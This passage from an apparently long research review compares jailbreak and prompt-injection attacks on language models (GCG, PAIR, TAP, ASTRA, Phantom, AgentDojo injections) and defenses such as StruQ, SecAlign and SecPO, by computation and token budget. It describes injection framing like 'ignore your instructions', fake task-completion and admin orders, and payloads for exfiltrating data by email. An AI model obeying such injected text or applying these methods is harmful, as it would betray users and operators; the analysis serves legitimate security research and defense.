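The measured failure rate would then fall exponentially even though the request was completely safe. The runs without a suffix used the same judge and didn't show this decline, so the judge must have been fairly reliable on plain refusals. It may be less reliable on the odd replies that suffixes can produce. In one example, GPT-4 was asked for fake news that could cause panic, with a suffix that happened to contain the word "Melbourne", and wrote a story about aliens invading Melbourne. The judge in that test, also GPT-4, counted the story as a refusal, mainly because it contained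 no instructions for anything illegal.

### Comparing jailbreaks at equal computation

Attempts are hard to compare across methods. One attempt might be a single reply in Best-of-N, a rewritten prompt in PAIR, or one round of GCG's search. Floating-point operations (FLOPs) provide a common unit. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses the standard estimate that a model with $d$ parameters needs

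$$2 \times d \times (\text{number of tokens})$$

FLOPs to process or write text. Computing gradients takes an additional backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses FLOPs to compare four attacks on Llama 3.1-8B with 200 harmful requests. GPT-5 graded the replies from 1 to 10 for how seriously they broke the safety rules and how well they served the request. The paper calls the average grade "ASR", but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. An average of 5.16 could mean that 46 percent of replies scored 10 and the rest 1, or that all of them scored about 5.

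Scores rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Wang and colleagues fitted each curve with

$$\text{score}(B) = a + b\,(1 - e^{-cB}),$$

where $B$ is the computation in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), $a$ is the starting score and $a + b$ is the ceiling. From their fitted values, one can calculate how much computation each attack needs to reach an average score of 8:

| Attack | Starting score | Ceiling | TFLOPs to reach a score of 8 | Ceiling for relevance |
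|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.11 | 9.80 | 0 | 3.86 |
| AutoDAN | 7.17 | 8.92 | 2,600 | 3.00 |
| Best-of-N | 3.79 | 8.83 | 3,400 | 5.38 |
| GCG | 3.19 | 5.16 | never | 1.46 |

PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts for another, beats GCG at equal computation. Its lead shrinks from 5.9 to 4.6 points as computation increases, partly because PAIR has almost no room left to improve. Wang and colleagues also report that PAIR needs 1,391 TFLOPs to achieve half of its total improvement and Best-of-N needs 1,322, but that half amounts to only about a third of a point for PAIR and 2.5 points for Best-of-N.

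The last column comes from a separate grade, from 0 to 10, for how closely a reply matches the content the attacker wanted. All four attacks score much lower here, so many replies that broke the rules were of little use to the attacker. Best-of-N moves into first place, probably because its small spelling changes preserve the original request. PAIR may change the request while rewriting it.

GCG may also have received too little computation for a fair test. It reaches 95 percent of its fitted improvement at about 13,900 TFLOPs. By the standard estimate, that is enough to process about 870,000 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. If each candidate takes 50 tokens, including the request, the suffix and the target reply, this covers about 17,000 candidates, or 34 of GCG's usual 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues also wrapped the suffix in a handwritten prompt, which would make each candidate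 longer and reduce the number of rounds further. Unless they evaluated fewer candidates per round or used less computation for each one, the fitted ceiling of 5.16 describes a very short GCG search.

Wang and colleagues tested two explanations for PAIR's advantage. One was that PAIR had an easier goal, since its attacking model can aim for any harmful reply while GCG aims for an exact string. When they told PAIR's attacking model to aim for GCG's string, PAIR's ceiling fell from 9.80 to 8.60, still far above GCG's, so the goal accounts for only a small part of the difference.

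They then tested whether PAIR takes better steps than GCG when searching for prompts. Starting from the same seven prompts, they measured how PAIR's next rewrite and a single GCG step each changed the loss that GCG tries to reduce. PAIR reduced it in six cases and GCG in two. When they made GCG's steps as large as PAIR's by changing 30 tokens at once, GCG increased the loss in all seven cases.

The 30-token version doesn't represent GCG well, because GCG normally changes one token at a time. But the experiment does show that GCG can't be sped up just by changing more tokens at once. A rewriting model can change a whole sentence and keep its parts consistent, which would take many rounds for a search that swaps single tokens.

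### What FLOPs leave out

An attack's total in FLOPs depends on what the researchers include. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a measure called computational pressure, the total FLOPs that an attack uses over a fixed number of refinement steps, averaged across prompts. This total includes gradients and calls to the target model, any attacking model and the judge that decides when to stop. Wang and colleagues' formula leaves out the judge, so an attack that checks every reply with a large judge could have a much lower total under their formula than under computational pressure.

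Averaging across prompts also hides the difference between easy and hard requests. If 99 requests each take 1 TFLOP to break and one takes 10,000, the average is about 101 TFLOPs, which is far from both values.

Neither measure counts work done before the attack. The N-gram paper points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would count as zero FLOPs. AutoDAN, for example, starts from a handwritten prompt, which may help explain its starting score of 7.17 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. PAIR likewise benefits from what its attacking model learned in training.

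*Fair ASR* (2026) objects that FLOPs combine resources with very different practical limits, and that nobody outside the company knows exactly how many FLOPs a closed model uses. It instead compares black-box jailbreaks by the number of calls to the target. The two measures can rank attacks differently. Calls to a model on the attacker's own hardware use only computation, but a commercial provider can limit or notice calls to its service. An attacker worried about being blocked might prefer a method that does a lot of computation on a private model and makes only a few calls to the target.

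### Exchange rates

The cost of exchanging tokens for attempts is easy to estimate, at least on an open model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a 15-token question with a 512-token reply takes about 8.4 TFLOPs. The same standard estimate gives the cost of the other options:

| What the attacker does | TFLOPs | Equivalent number of replies to the plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the plain question once | 8.4 | 1 |
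| Sends a 677-token handwritten prompt once | 19 | 2 |
| Sends a 25,600-token many-shot prompt once | 418 | 50 |
| Runs a standard GCG search | 205,000 | 24,000 |

The GCG figure counts only the 256,000 candidate evaluations, at 50 tokens each, and leaves out the gradient computations. The handwritten prompt only about doubles the computation per attempt, because generating the 512-token reply takes about 8.2 TFLOPs with either prompt. The many-shot figure is somewhat too low because the estimate ignores the extra computation that attention needs over a long context.

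These exchange rates compare the resources that attacks use, not how well they succeed. Researchers have measured only a few exchange rates for success. Wang and colleagues measured how their judge's scores rise with FLOPs for four attacks. Halder and colleagues measured success against the number of attempts, with and without a suffix, so their curves show how many attempts without a suffix match the success rate of a particular suffix on a particular model. Chu and colleagues' results include one such comparison, in which 50 attempts with altered settings did better on average than a GCG suffix.

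None of these experiments measures how many FLOPs or attempts one additional optimized token is equivalent to. That would require optimizing separate suffixes at several lengths, with several compute budgets for each length, and sampling many replies to each resulting suffix.

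## How long a prompt injection has to be when the model has no special training

Many language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. If nobody has trained the model to resist this, an attacker can often just write the payload into the data, without adding optimized tokens. Experiments on such models therefore mostly measure how much a few extra tokens improve an injection that already works some of the time.

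### What a line of framing adds

Liu and colleagues built their injections from seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and judging whether a film review is positive. Each task served both as the user's task and as the attacker's, which gave 49 combinations. Each injection contained an instruction and data to apply it to. For example, a user might ask whether a text message is spam, while text added to the message tells the model to judge a film review.

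The simplest version contained only the instruction and the data. Other versions put handwritten framing in front of them, and the "combined attack" used every kind of framing. The scores below are for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, two commercial models from 2023.

| Framing before the injected task | Approximate tokens of framing | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A line break | 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
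| A sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions | 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A false statement that the user's task is complete | 4 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| No user's task, only the attacker's | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The score measures how well the model did the attacker's task, not the attack success rate, so a model that obeys the injection but misjudges the film review gets no credit. The last row shows how well each model did when given the attacker's task directly, which is roughly the highest score an injection can reach. On GPT-4, the combined attack came within 0.01 of that limit, and the version without framing reached about four-fifths of it.

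The number of tokens in an injection's framing is a weak predictor of how useful that framing is. On GPT-4, a line break helped the injection about as much as a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions.

### Shorter instructions and shorter data

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the injected data and the injected instruction separately, using the combined attack on GPT-4. They shortened the data by keeping only the first tokens of each text. The score rose with the number of tokens kept and then leveled off, and they conclude that the attack works well when the injected data is longer than about 30 tokens.

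Below 30 tokens, the model didn't have enough information to do the attacker's task correctly. If the attacker cuts a film review off after five tokens, the remaining words may not show whether the reviewer liked the film. GPT-4 could follow the injection but guess wrong, which would lower the score. The 30-token figure therefore describes how much text these tasks need, and redirecting the model might take much less. An attacker who wants a fixed output, such as the word "yes" in the résumé example, needs hardly any data.

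Liu and colleagues wrote versions of the injected instruction that were about 10, 20 and 60 tokens long. Length made almost no difference when the attacker's task was judging sentiment, but it could matter for grammar correction. They attribute this to grammar correction being a harder task, which the model needs explained more fully. They report that instructions longer than about 20 tokens performed well across tasks.

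These versions differ in more than length. The 60-token instruction for judging sentiment includes three worked examples, while the shorter ones have none. The 10-token instruction for detecting hate covers only hateful text, while the longer ones also cover offensive language, so the model's task may be different. The token labels are also imprecise. One instruction labeled as about 20 tokens has 34 words.

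Neither figure includes the framing, which was the same throughout. With 20 tokens of instruction, 30 of data and 11 of framing, the attacker would inject about 60 tokens in total.

### Four optimized tokens in a retrieved document

In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) attacked such systems by planting a single document that the system was meant to retrieve only when the question contained a chosen trigger, such as "xbox".

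The planted passage has three parts: one set of optimized tokens that gets the passage retrieved, another that makes the model obey, and a payload containing the instructions. In the experiment on length, the payload was an instruction for Vicuna-7B to write negatively about the trigger and to begin by saying that it hated the trigger.

To find the tokens that make the model obey, Chaudhari and colleagues used a variant of GCG that changes several tokens at once. It ran for only 16 rounds of 64 candidates, a far shorter search than a standard GCG run. The table gives success by the number of these tokens. (The figures for zero tokens come from a separate comparison in the same paper.)

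| Trigger | 0 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazon" | 57.3% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| "lebron james" | 17.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| "xbox" | 68.0% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Average | 47.5% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |

The first four tokens raised average success by more than 30 percentage points, and the next 28 added less than seven. Each figure comes from 75 answers, with 25 questions in each of three runs. For "amazon", the rise from 81.3 to 89.3 percent is only six answers, which could easily be chance. For "lebron james", going from 4 tokens to 32 gained two answers.

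Failed retrieval may also have hidden some of the benefit of extra tokens. The system didn't retrieve the planted passage for 9.3 percent of the "amazon" questions and 10.7 percent of the "xbox" questions. If those questions count as failures, which seems likely from the figures, success could not exceed 90.7 percent for "amazon" and 89.3 percent for "xbox". At 16 tokens, both attacks were one answer short of these limits, so using 32 tokens could barely improve them. For "lebron james" the limit was 96 percent, and success stayed below it but still changed little as tokens were added.

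Some models followed the payload's instructions without any optimized tokens. With the same three triggers and only the payload, the attack succeeded in 80 to 91 percent of cases on Gemma-2B and 85 to 96 percent on Llama 3-8B. A payload telling Llama 3-8B to email the retrieved text to the attacker worked 54.7 percent of the time alone and 64.0 percent with optimized tokens.

Harmful goals were much harder to achieve. Payloads with instructions to produce insults or death threats never worked by themselves. Chaudhari and colleagues increased both the number of tokens and the number of search rounds to 128, and then got insults from Vicuna-7B in 52 percent of cases and death threats from Llama 3-8B in 28 percent. Because both increased at once, it isn't clear how much the extra tokens helped. The attack also had to overcome the models' safety training, so it was partly a jailbreak.

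The whole passage is much longer than these counts, because getting it retrieved takes far more tokens than getting the model to obey. With the trigger "xbox", retrieval failed 82.3 percent of the time when the attacker used 32 tokens for retrieval, 56 percent with 64, and 4 percent with 128. An attacker who used 128 tokens for retrieval, 16 to make the model obey and about 20 for the payload would inject roughly 165 tokens, of which 144 are optimized.

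### Before or after the payload

In the experiments above, the optimized tokens that make the model obey came before the payload. When Chaudhari and colleagues put them after it instead, average success on Vicuna-7B fell from 86 to 44 percent. For "amazon" and "xbox", optimized tokens after the payload did worse than no optimized tokens. The position of the tokens therefore mattered far more than whether there were 4 or 32 of them.

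Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar pattern with agents. They ran GCG with 30 optimized tokens against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 20 office scenarios from AgentDojo. The total number of tokens was the same in all three conditions:

| Position of the 30 optimized tokens | Attack success rate | Scenarios in which at least one of four attempts worked |
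|---|---|---|
| 15 before the payload and 15 after | about 14% | about 35% |
| All before | about 8% | about 20% |
| All after | about 3% | about 10% |

The exact percentages in the last column are uncertain because they represent only about seven, four and two of 20 scenarios. But both studies found that attacks worked worst with all the tokens after the payload, where Chen and colleagues put them when they adapted GCG from jailbreaks.

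Suffixes may do poorly in retrieval systems because other passages can come between them and the model's reply, so they lose any advantage that being close to the reply might give. This explanation works less well for agents, since in an example that Hofer and colleagues print, the injection is at the end of a tool's output, immediately before the reply. The best position may depend on the task and on how well the search handles each position.

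### Injections against agents

An injection against an agent often has to make the agent act, not just change its reply. In AgentDojo, an injection succeeds only if the agent carries out the action the attacker wants, such as sending an email or transferring money to a specific account. Hofer and colleagues tested 80 such scenarios, covering office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

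The payload alone worked in about 25 percent of cases on Slack and 20 percent in banking, but almost never in the office and travel scenarios. GCG, with 15 optimized tokens on each side of the payload, raised average success on Qwen3-4B to 23.0 percent. Hofer and colleagues also tried the same number of random tokens, which did significantly worse, so the added length doesn't explain GCG's results.

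A longer search might have found better tokens of the same length. GCG evaluated about 205,000 candidates per run, in 800 rounds of 256. In a test on the Slack and office scenarios, choosing replacement tokens at random worked at least as well as using the gradient, succeeding about 33 percent of the time compared with 25 percent. So the gradient search probably missed effective 30-token injections.

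TAP, the strongest attack in the study, extends PAIR by writing several injections at each step and revising only the most promising. Without access to the model's weights, TAP succeeded 44.6 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B, almost twice as often as GCG.

Hofer and colleagues print both a GCG injection and a TAP injection for only one scenario, and the two are roughly similar in length. The GCG injection is about 60 tokens long, with a payload of about 30 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb and 30 optimized tokens. The TAP injection, which poses as an urgent order from an administrator, is about 80 tokens long. This is only one pair of examples, but 80 tokens is within the range of 40 to 290 that Damianakis and Psounis's medians imply for other readable attacks on agents.

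Much of an agent injection's length comes from details that the attacker can't leave out. A payload meant to make the agent email a particular address has to include that address, unless it already appears elsewhere in the input. But the attacker doesn't need to explain how to send email, because the agent's input already contains instructions for its tools.

The quality of the writing mattered a great deal. Hofer and colleagues also used TAP to write reusable text that could surround many different payloads. Against Qwen3-4B, this text succeeded 45.2 percent of the time when the attacking model was GPT-5, but only 10.7 percent of the time when it was GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. A token budget doesn't capture this difference, because a stronger model can write more effective text with the same number of tokens.

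### GPT-5 as the target

Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded only 4.5 percent of the time with injections written for a single scenario and 4.7 percent with reusable text. With reusable text, at least one of four attempts worked in 30 percent of scenarios, compared with about 14 percent for injections written for a single scenario.

Fake orders from an administrator mostly failed against GPT-5. The injections that worked looked like part of the document the user had asked about. In one case, the user asked the agent to read a bill, and the injection was payment details with the attacker's account number. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more information before acting, which usually stopped the attack.

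GCG's tokens rarely worked on models other than the ones they were made for. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Those optimized for a single scenario succeeded 61.3 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.7 percent on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of tokens was the same in every case, so finding that 30 tokens are enough for one model is little evidence that 30 are enough for another.

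In an earlier study of ten models from 2023, Liu and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and the attack's score. They suspected that larger models were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. GPT-5 is much more capable than those models, yet it is hard to attack. Hofer and colleagues attribute GPT-5's resistance partly to its safety training, so it may not count as a model without special training.

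### Shortening a prompt that makes a model stop

Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, tried to reduce the number of tokens in an attack with an unusual goal. The attack makes DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, return an empty answer rather than carry out a new task.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When its reasoning from an earlier math problem is used as a new prompt, the model sometimes returns nothing. Cui and colleagues suspect that the prompt confuses the model about where its reasoning ends, so the answer gets treated as part of the reasoning and nothing is left to return. Earlier versions of the attack used long word problems, with some prompts exceeding 5,000 tokens.

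Cui and colleagues asked the model to add, subtract, multiply or divide two random numbers, fed its reasoning back to it, and kept that reasoning as a prompt if the model then returned an empty answer. They needed an average of 1.25 tries per prompt. The prompts were still long, averaging about 2,600 tokens for subtraction and 6,900 for division.

They then had another language model shorten the prompts by removing redundant calculations while keeping passages in which the model checks or questions itself. They report an average "compression rate" of about 60 percent, defined as

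$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{\text{average tokens after compression}}{\text{average tokens before compression}}.$$

A lower rate means a shorter prompt. At a rate of 60 percent, the prompts lost 40 percent of their tokens, which would cut a 2,600-token subtraction prompt to about 1,560 tokens.

Compression sharply raised the success rate of subtraction prompts, to 65.3 percent, but significantly lowered it for multiplication and division prompts. The multiplication prompts had been among the most successful, but after being compressed to less than half their length, about 2,700 tokens on average, they worked 33.3 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the logic of the text than on its length.

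The results don't show how short the attack could be, because the procedure discarded any prompt that the compressing model had shortened too much, and some of those prompts might have worked. After four failed attempts, the procedure kept the original prompt. This happened often with Moonshot, one of the compressing models, whose versions were generally very short.

The experiment also didn't test whether the attack works inside someone else's data. Cui and colleagues define the attack as text added to a normal prompt, but they tested the attack text alone, reasoning that it is so much longer than a normal prompt that the prompt would hardly matter. That may be reasonable for a 5,000-token attack added to a short question, but it is less convincing for a shortened attack hidden in a long document.

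For these reasons, the thousands of tokens in this experiment are not comparable to the 60 or so that redirected GPT-4. The attack exploits a fault in how one model ends its reasoning, and Cui and colleagues generally got a normal answer when they made the model's output begin with a single space.

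## Prompt injection against models trained to ignore injected instructions

Some developers train a model to obey only the user's instructions and to treat any instructions in the data as ordinary text. SecAlign, one defense of this kind, at first seemed to stop nearly all injections that used 20 optimized tokens. Later attacks broke SecAlign and its successor, some by using more tokens and others by still using 20 but searching for them more effectively.

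### How StruQ and SecAlign work

StruQ, the earlier defense, borrows an idea from database security. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type commands that the database executes. The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately. Chen and colleagues wanted the same separation for language models, which receive instructions and data as a single sequence.

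StruQ marks the instruction, the data and the start of the reply with delimiters that contain reserved tokens. A filter removes these tokens from the data before the model reads it. Without the filter, an attacker could try to make the model treat the user's task as finished by writing a fake reply to the user's question, followed by a real delimiter and a new instruction. The attacker can still try this with imitation delimiters, so the model has to learn to ignore instructions in the data regardless of the text around them.

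In StruQ, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a base model, one that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, on two kinds of examples. Some contain only the user's instruction and ordinary data. Others have an extra instruction in the data, and the correct reply ignores it. In tests on Llama and Mistral models trained this way, handwritten injections succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. On Llama, StruQ also cut TAP's success rate from 97 to 9 percent, but GCG's only from 97 to 58 percent.

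In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) suggested that StruQ's weakness lay in its training objective, which raises the probability of the correct reply without specifically lowering the probability of the reply the attacker wants. Because a language model has many possible replies, both of these can become more probable at the expense of the rest.

For each input that contains an injected instruction, SecAlign trains the model to prefer a reply that answers the user over one that obeys the attacker. This technique, preference optimization, is commonly used to train models to follow human values. Here it needs no human raters, because the right reply is always the one that answers the user.

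The models were trained on simple injections, either a bare instruction in the data or a fake reply followed by an instruction. Even so, all the handwritten injections in the tests failed against these models, and optimized ones mostly succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

The SecAlign paper assumes an attacker who can inject text of any length, but the original GCG tests of both defenses used only the standard 20-token suffix. SecAlign's tests also included NeuralExec, which puts optimized tokens on both sides of the payload. But NeuralExec optimizes its tokens to work across many inputs, which is harder than fitting them to one.

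### ASTRA's attention loss

Random replacements had lowered GCG's loss about as well as replacements chosen by gradient, so Pandya and colleagues concluded that this loss guides the search poorly. They designed ASTRA, an attack that starts with a different loss.

ASTRA relies on the idea that a model would simply follow the payload if the input contained nothing else. Whenever a model produces a token, its attention heads (a typical model has more than a thousand) each distribute their attention over the preceding tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If a head gives weight $A_j$ to token $j$, and $J$ is the set of payload tokens, ASTRA's loss for that head is

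$$1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_j.$$

A head that places 30 percent of its attention on the payload has a loss of 0.7. At a loss of zero, the head places all its attention on the payload and none on the user's instruction. The jailbreak suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied drew attention to themselves, whereas ASTRA's optimized tokens are meant to direct it to the readable instruction beside them.

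Pandya and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each head's attention affect the probability of the target reply. They dropped the least sensitive 75 percent of heads and weighted the rest by sensitivity. This lowered the loss further than treating all heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

ASTRA uses the same search procedure as GCG. It uses the attention loss for the first 350 rounds and GCG's usual loss for the last 150, so the attention loss mainly provides a good starting point.

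### From 20 to 35 tokens

StruQ's and SecAlign's developers tested their models on 208 cases from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for evaluating assistants. Pandya and colleagues picked 50 of these at random, but their hardware couldn't handle ten, so they report results for 40. The missing ten were probably among the longest, because the memory ASTRA needs grows with the square of the input's length.

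The payload was again "Print exactly 'Hacked!'", and the reply had to start with "Hacked" for the attack to count as a success. GCG and ASTRA each ran for 500 rounds of 512 candidates. The table shows their success rates against the SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Optimized tokens | Before the payload | After the payload | Llama, GCG | Llama, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
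|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 15 | 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The most successful attack had a success rate of 82.5 percent and injected about 41 tokens, including the payload. The paper's abstract gives only "up to 70%" and its introduction up to 80 percent.

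Attacks on StruQ succeeded without any extra tokens. With the original 20-token suffix, GCG succeeded in 28 of the 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of the 40 on Llama. Pandya and colleagues then ran ASTRA on the remaining cases, where it succeeded in 10 of 12 on Mistral and 8 of 17 on Llama. At least one of the two attacks therefore worked in 95 percent of cases on Mistral and 77.5 percent on Llama.

### Whether the extra tokens caused the rise

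On Llama, ASTRA succeeded in 8 of 40 cases with 20 tokens and 23 of 40 with 25. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide (about 11 to 35 percent and 42 to 72 percent), but they don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

But going from 20 to 25 tokens also lets the attacker write before the payload, because the suffix has 20 tokens in every row of the table and all the additional tokens go before the payload.

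On models without special training, attacks that put all the optimized tokens after the payload did worst. If SecAlign models respond similarly, moving five of the original 20 tokens to the front might have produced much of the gain without lengthening the attack.

The number of additional cases gained at each step is compatible with this explanation:

| Step | Llama, GCG | Llama, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
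|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 tokens | 8 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 25 to 30 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 to 35 tokens | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In three of the four columns, adding the first five tokens before the payload gained more cases than adding the next ten. Diminishing returns could also explain this pattern, so it isn't conclusive. Two experiments that Pandya and colleagues don't report would help: one with 25 tokens all after the payload, and one with 20 tokens split into 5 before and 15 after.

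The later steps are a better test of the effect of length, because the attacker already has tokens on both sides of the payload. On Llama, ASTRA succeeded in 23 of 40 cases with 25 tokens and 29 with 35, with overlapping intervals of 42 to 72 percent and 57 to 84 percent. The overlap doesn't rule out a real effect. A case-by-case comparison could detect smaller differences, since the same cases appear at every length, but the paper gives only totals.

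Success rises at all eight of the later steps in length, which would be surprising if length made no difference, although five of these increases are of only one case. The average loss of both attacks also improved with more tokens and then seemed to level off. Every attack had the same number of rounds, so the longer ones were searched less thoroughly, which would tend to hide some of the benefit of length. Additional tokens probably help, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

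Changing the search made about as much difference as adding tokens. On Mistral, ASTRA with 20 tokens succeeded more often than GCG with 35. On Llama, ASTRA needed 25 tokens to beat GCG with 35. (ASTRA did have more time, since it took about twice as long as GCG to evaluate the same number of candidates.)

Even plain GCG may have been stronger in these tests than in SecAlign's original ones, where optimized attacks mostly succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. With the same 20-token suffix, it succeeded in 13 of 40 cases on Mistral. The starting string may partly explain the difference. Pandya and colleagues found that it strongly affects the success of a single run, and they recommend random starting strings over a fixed one.

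### Twenty tokens with a better search

*Claudini* (2026) kept the suffix at 20 tokens and improved only the search. The target was Meta-SecAlign, a later defended model from SecAlign's developers, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta-SecAlign reads untrusted text in a separate "input" role, and its training resembles SecAlign's.

The researchers gave AI coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a library of 33 published attack methods. The agents repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the results to write the next one. They mostly combined and retuned existing methods.

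The agents developed these algorithms without access to Meta-SecAlign and without working on prompt injection. Their task was to make other open models produce ten random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern or meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the task mainly measures how well the algorithm searches.

The researchers then used the algorithms to attack Meta-SecAlign on 50 AlpacaFarm instructions that the agents hadn't seen, again with "Hacked" as the target. On the 70B model, Opus's best algorithm and Kimi's best algorithm each succeeded in all 50 cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 41, or 82 percent, even with automatically tuned settings. The 95 percent intervals are about 93 to 100 percent for the new algorithms and 69 to 90 percent for the earlier method, so the improvement is probably real. On the 8B model, the success rate was 92 percent for Kimi's best algorithm and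 84 percent for Opus's.

A working 20-token suffix therefore existed for all 50 of these cases, so the best possible success rate, $S(20)$, is 100 percent. The earlier method failed on nine of them because its search didn't find a suffix that worked.

It is tempting to set the 84 and 92 percent on Meta-SecAlign-8B beside ASTRA's 20 percent on Llama-3-8B with the same number of tokens, but several things differ:

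| | Pandya and colleagues | *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|
| Defended models | SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | Meta-SecAlign-8B and 70B |
| Cases | 40 | 50 |
| Optimized tokens | 20 to 35 | 20 |
| Position | After the payload, with up to 15 before it | Suffix only |
| Limit on the search | 500 rounds of 512 candidates | $10^{17}$ FLOPs (8B) or $10^{18}$ FLOPs (70B) |
| Best result with 20 tokens | 20% (Llama), 75% (Mistral) | 92% (8B), 100% (70B) |

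The defended models were trained differently, so one may have been easier to attack. Mistral and Llama differed by 55 percentage points under ASTRA, even with the same defense and the same 20 tokens. *Claudini* also reports the best of several agent-written algorithms, which slightly favors them, although the 82 percent is also the best of several tuned methods.

Computation probably doesn't explain the gap. By the standard estimate, $10^{17}$ FLOPs let an 8-billion-parameter model process about 6 million tokens. Pandya and colleagues evaluated 256,000 candidates per case. If each input was about 100 tokens long, they processed roughly 26 million tokens, or fewer if they reused computation for the unchanged part of the input.

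The two experiments suggest that extra tokens help most when the search is weak. Earlier methods missed 20-token attacks on Meta-SecAlign that a better algorithm could find, and ASTRA and GCG may have missed such attacks on SecAlign's Llama model too. Extra tokens had also helped ARCA in tests where shorter solutions were known to exist. Neither experiment tried fewer than 20 tokens on these models, so suffixes much shorter than that could also work.

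### SecPO

Meta-SecAlign also fails against attackers who write ordinary text and revise it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied Meta-SecAlign's training to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.6-27B and tested the resulting models on a set of general instructions. Fixed injection templates succeeded in less than 3 percent of cases, but injections that an attacking model wrote for each case succeeded in 85 to 95 percent.

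SecPO, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, changes both the training injections and the loss. Meta-SecAlign's training injections come from a fixed template. For SecPO, an attacking model uses PAIR to improve each injection against the current version of the target model, with eight parallel searches of 30 rounds each. The target model then trains on the strongest of the 240 attempts.

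Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 data-center GPUs. Chen and colleagues reused the injections from that run to train the larger Qwen model, avoiding a second search. They didn't use GCG to make training injections because even the fastest gradient-based attacks take about a minute of GPU time per example.

The new loss corrects a flaw in how Meta-SecAlign uses its starting model. For an injected input, let $d$ be the log-probability of the reply that answers the user minus the log-probability of the reply that obeys the attacker. Training should raise $d$. Let $d_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference for the model before defensive training. The loss for one example is

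$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(d - d_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1 in these experiments. The further $d$ rises above $d_{\text{ref}}$, the less the loss pushes it up.

Meta-SecAlign computes $d_{\text{ref}}$ on the injected input, but the undefended model tends to follow injections, so $d_{\text{ref}}$ is low and the push fades early. SecPO computes $d_{\text{ref}}$ on the same input without the injection, where the undefended model answers the user. If $d_{\text{ref}}$ is −20 with the injection and 60 without it, then once training has raised $d$ to 20, the push is at 1.8 percent of its maximum under Meta-SecAlign's loss and 98.2 percent under SecPO's. With SecPO, the model therefore keeps learning from the injections that the undefended model would have followed.

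The table gives success rates on the general instructions. In the genetic search, an attacking model generates new injections from earlier successful ones. PISmith trains a small attacking model for each target.

| Attack | Attempts per case | Llama, Meta-SecAlign | Llama, SecPO | Qwen, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 6 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search | up to 800 | 89.1% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
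| TAP | up to 800 | 84.6% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith | 10 | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

On Llama, the stronger training injections alone lowered the genetic search's success rate from 89.1 to 29.2 percent, and adding the new loss lowered it further, to 12.3 percent. The models' scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when all nine votes from three models agreed. This judge was strict, but it made no errors on 1,024 replies they checked by hand.

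SecPO's protection carried over to agents, even though its training contained no agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts each, the genetic search succeeded 78.8 percent of the time against Qwen trained with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8 percent of the time against Qwen trained with SecPO. It succeeded 11.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.5, which is too close to the SecPO result to rank the two models on 80 scenarios.

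### What an attack on SecPO costs

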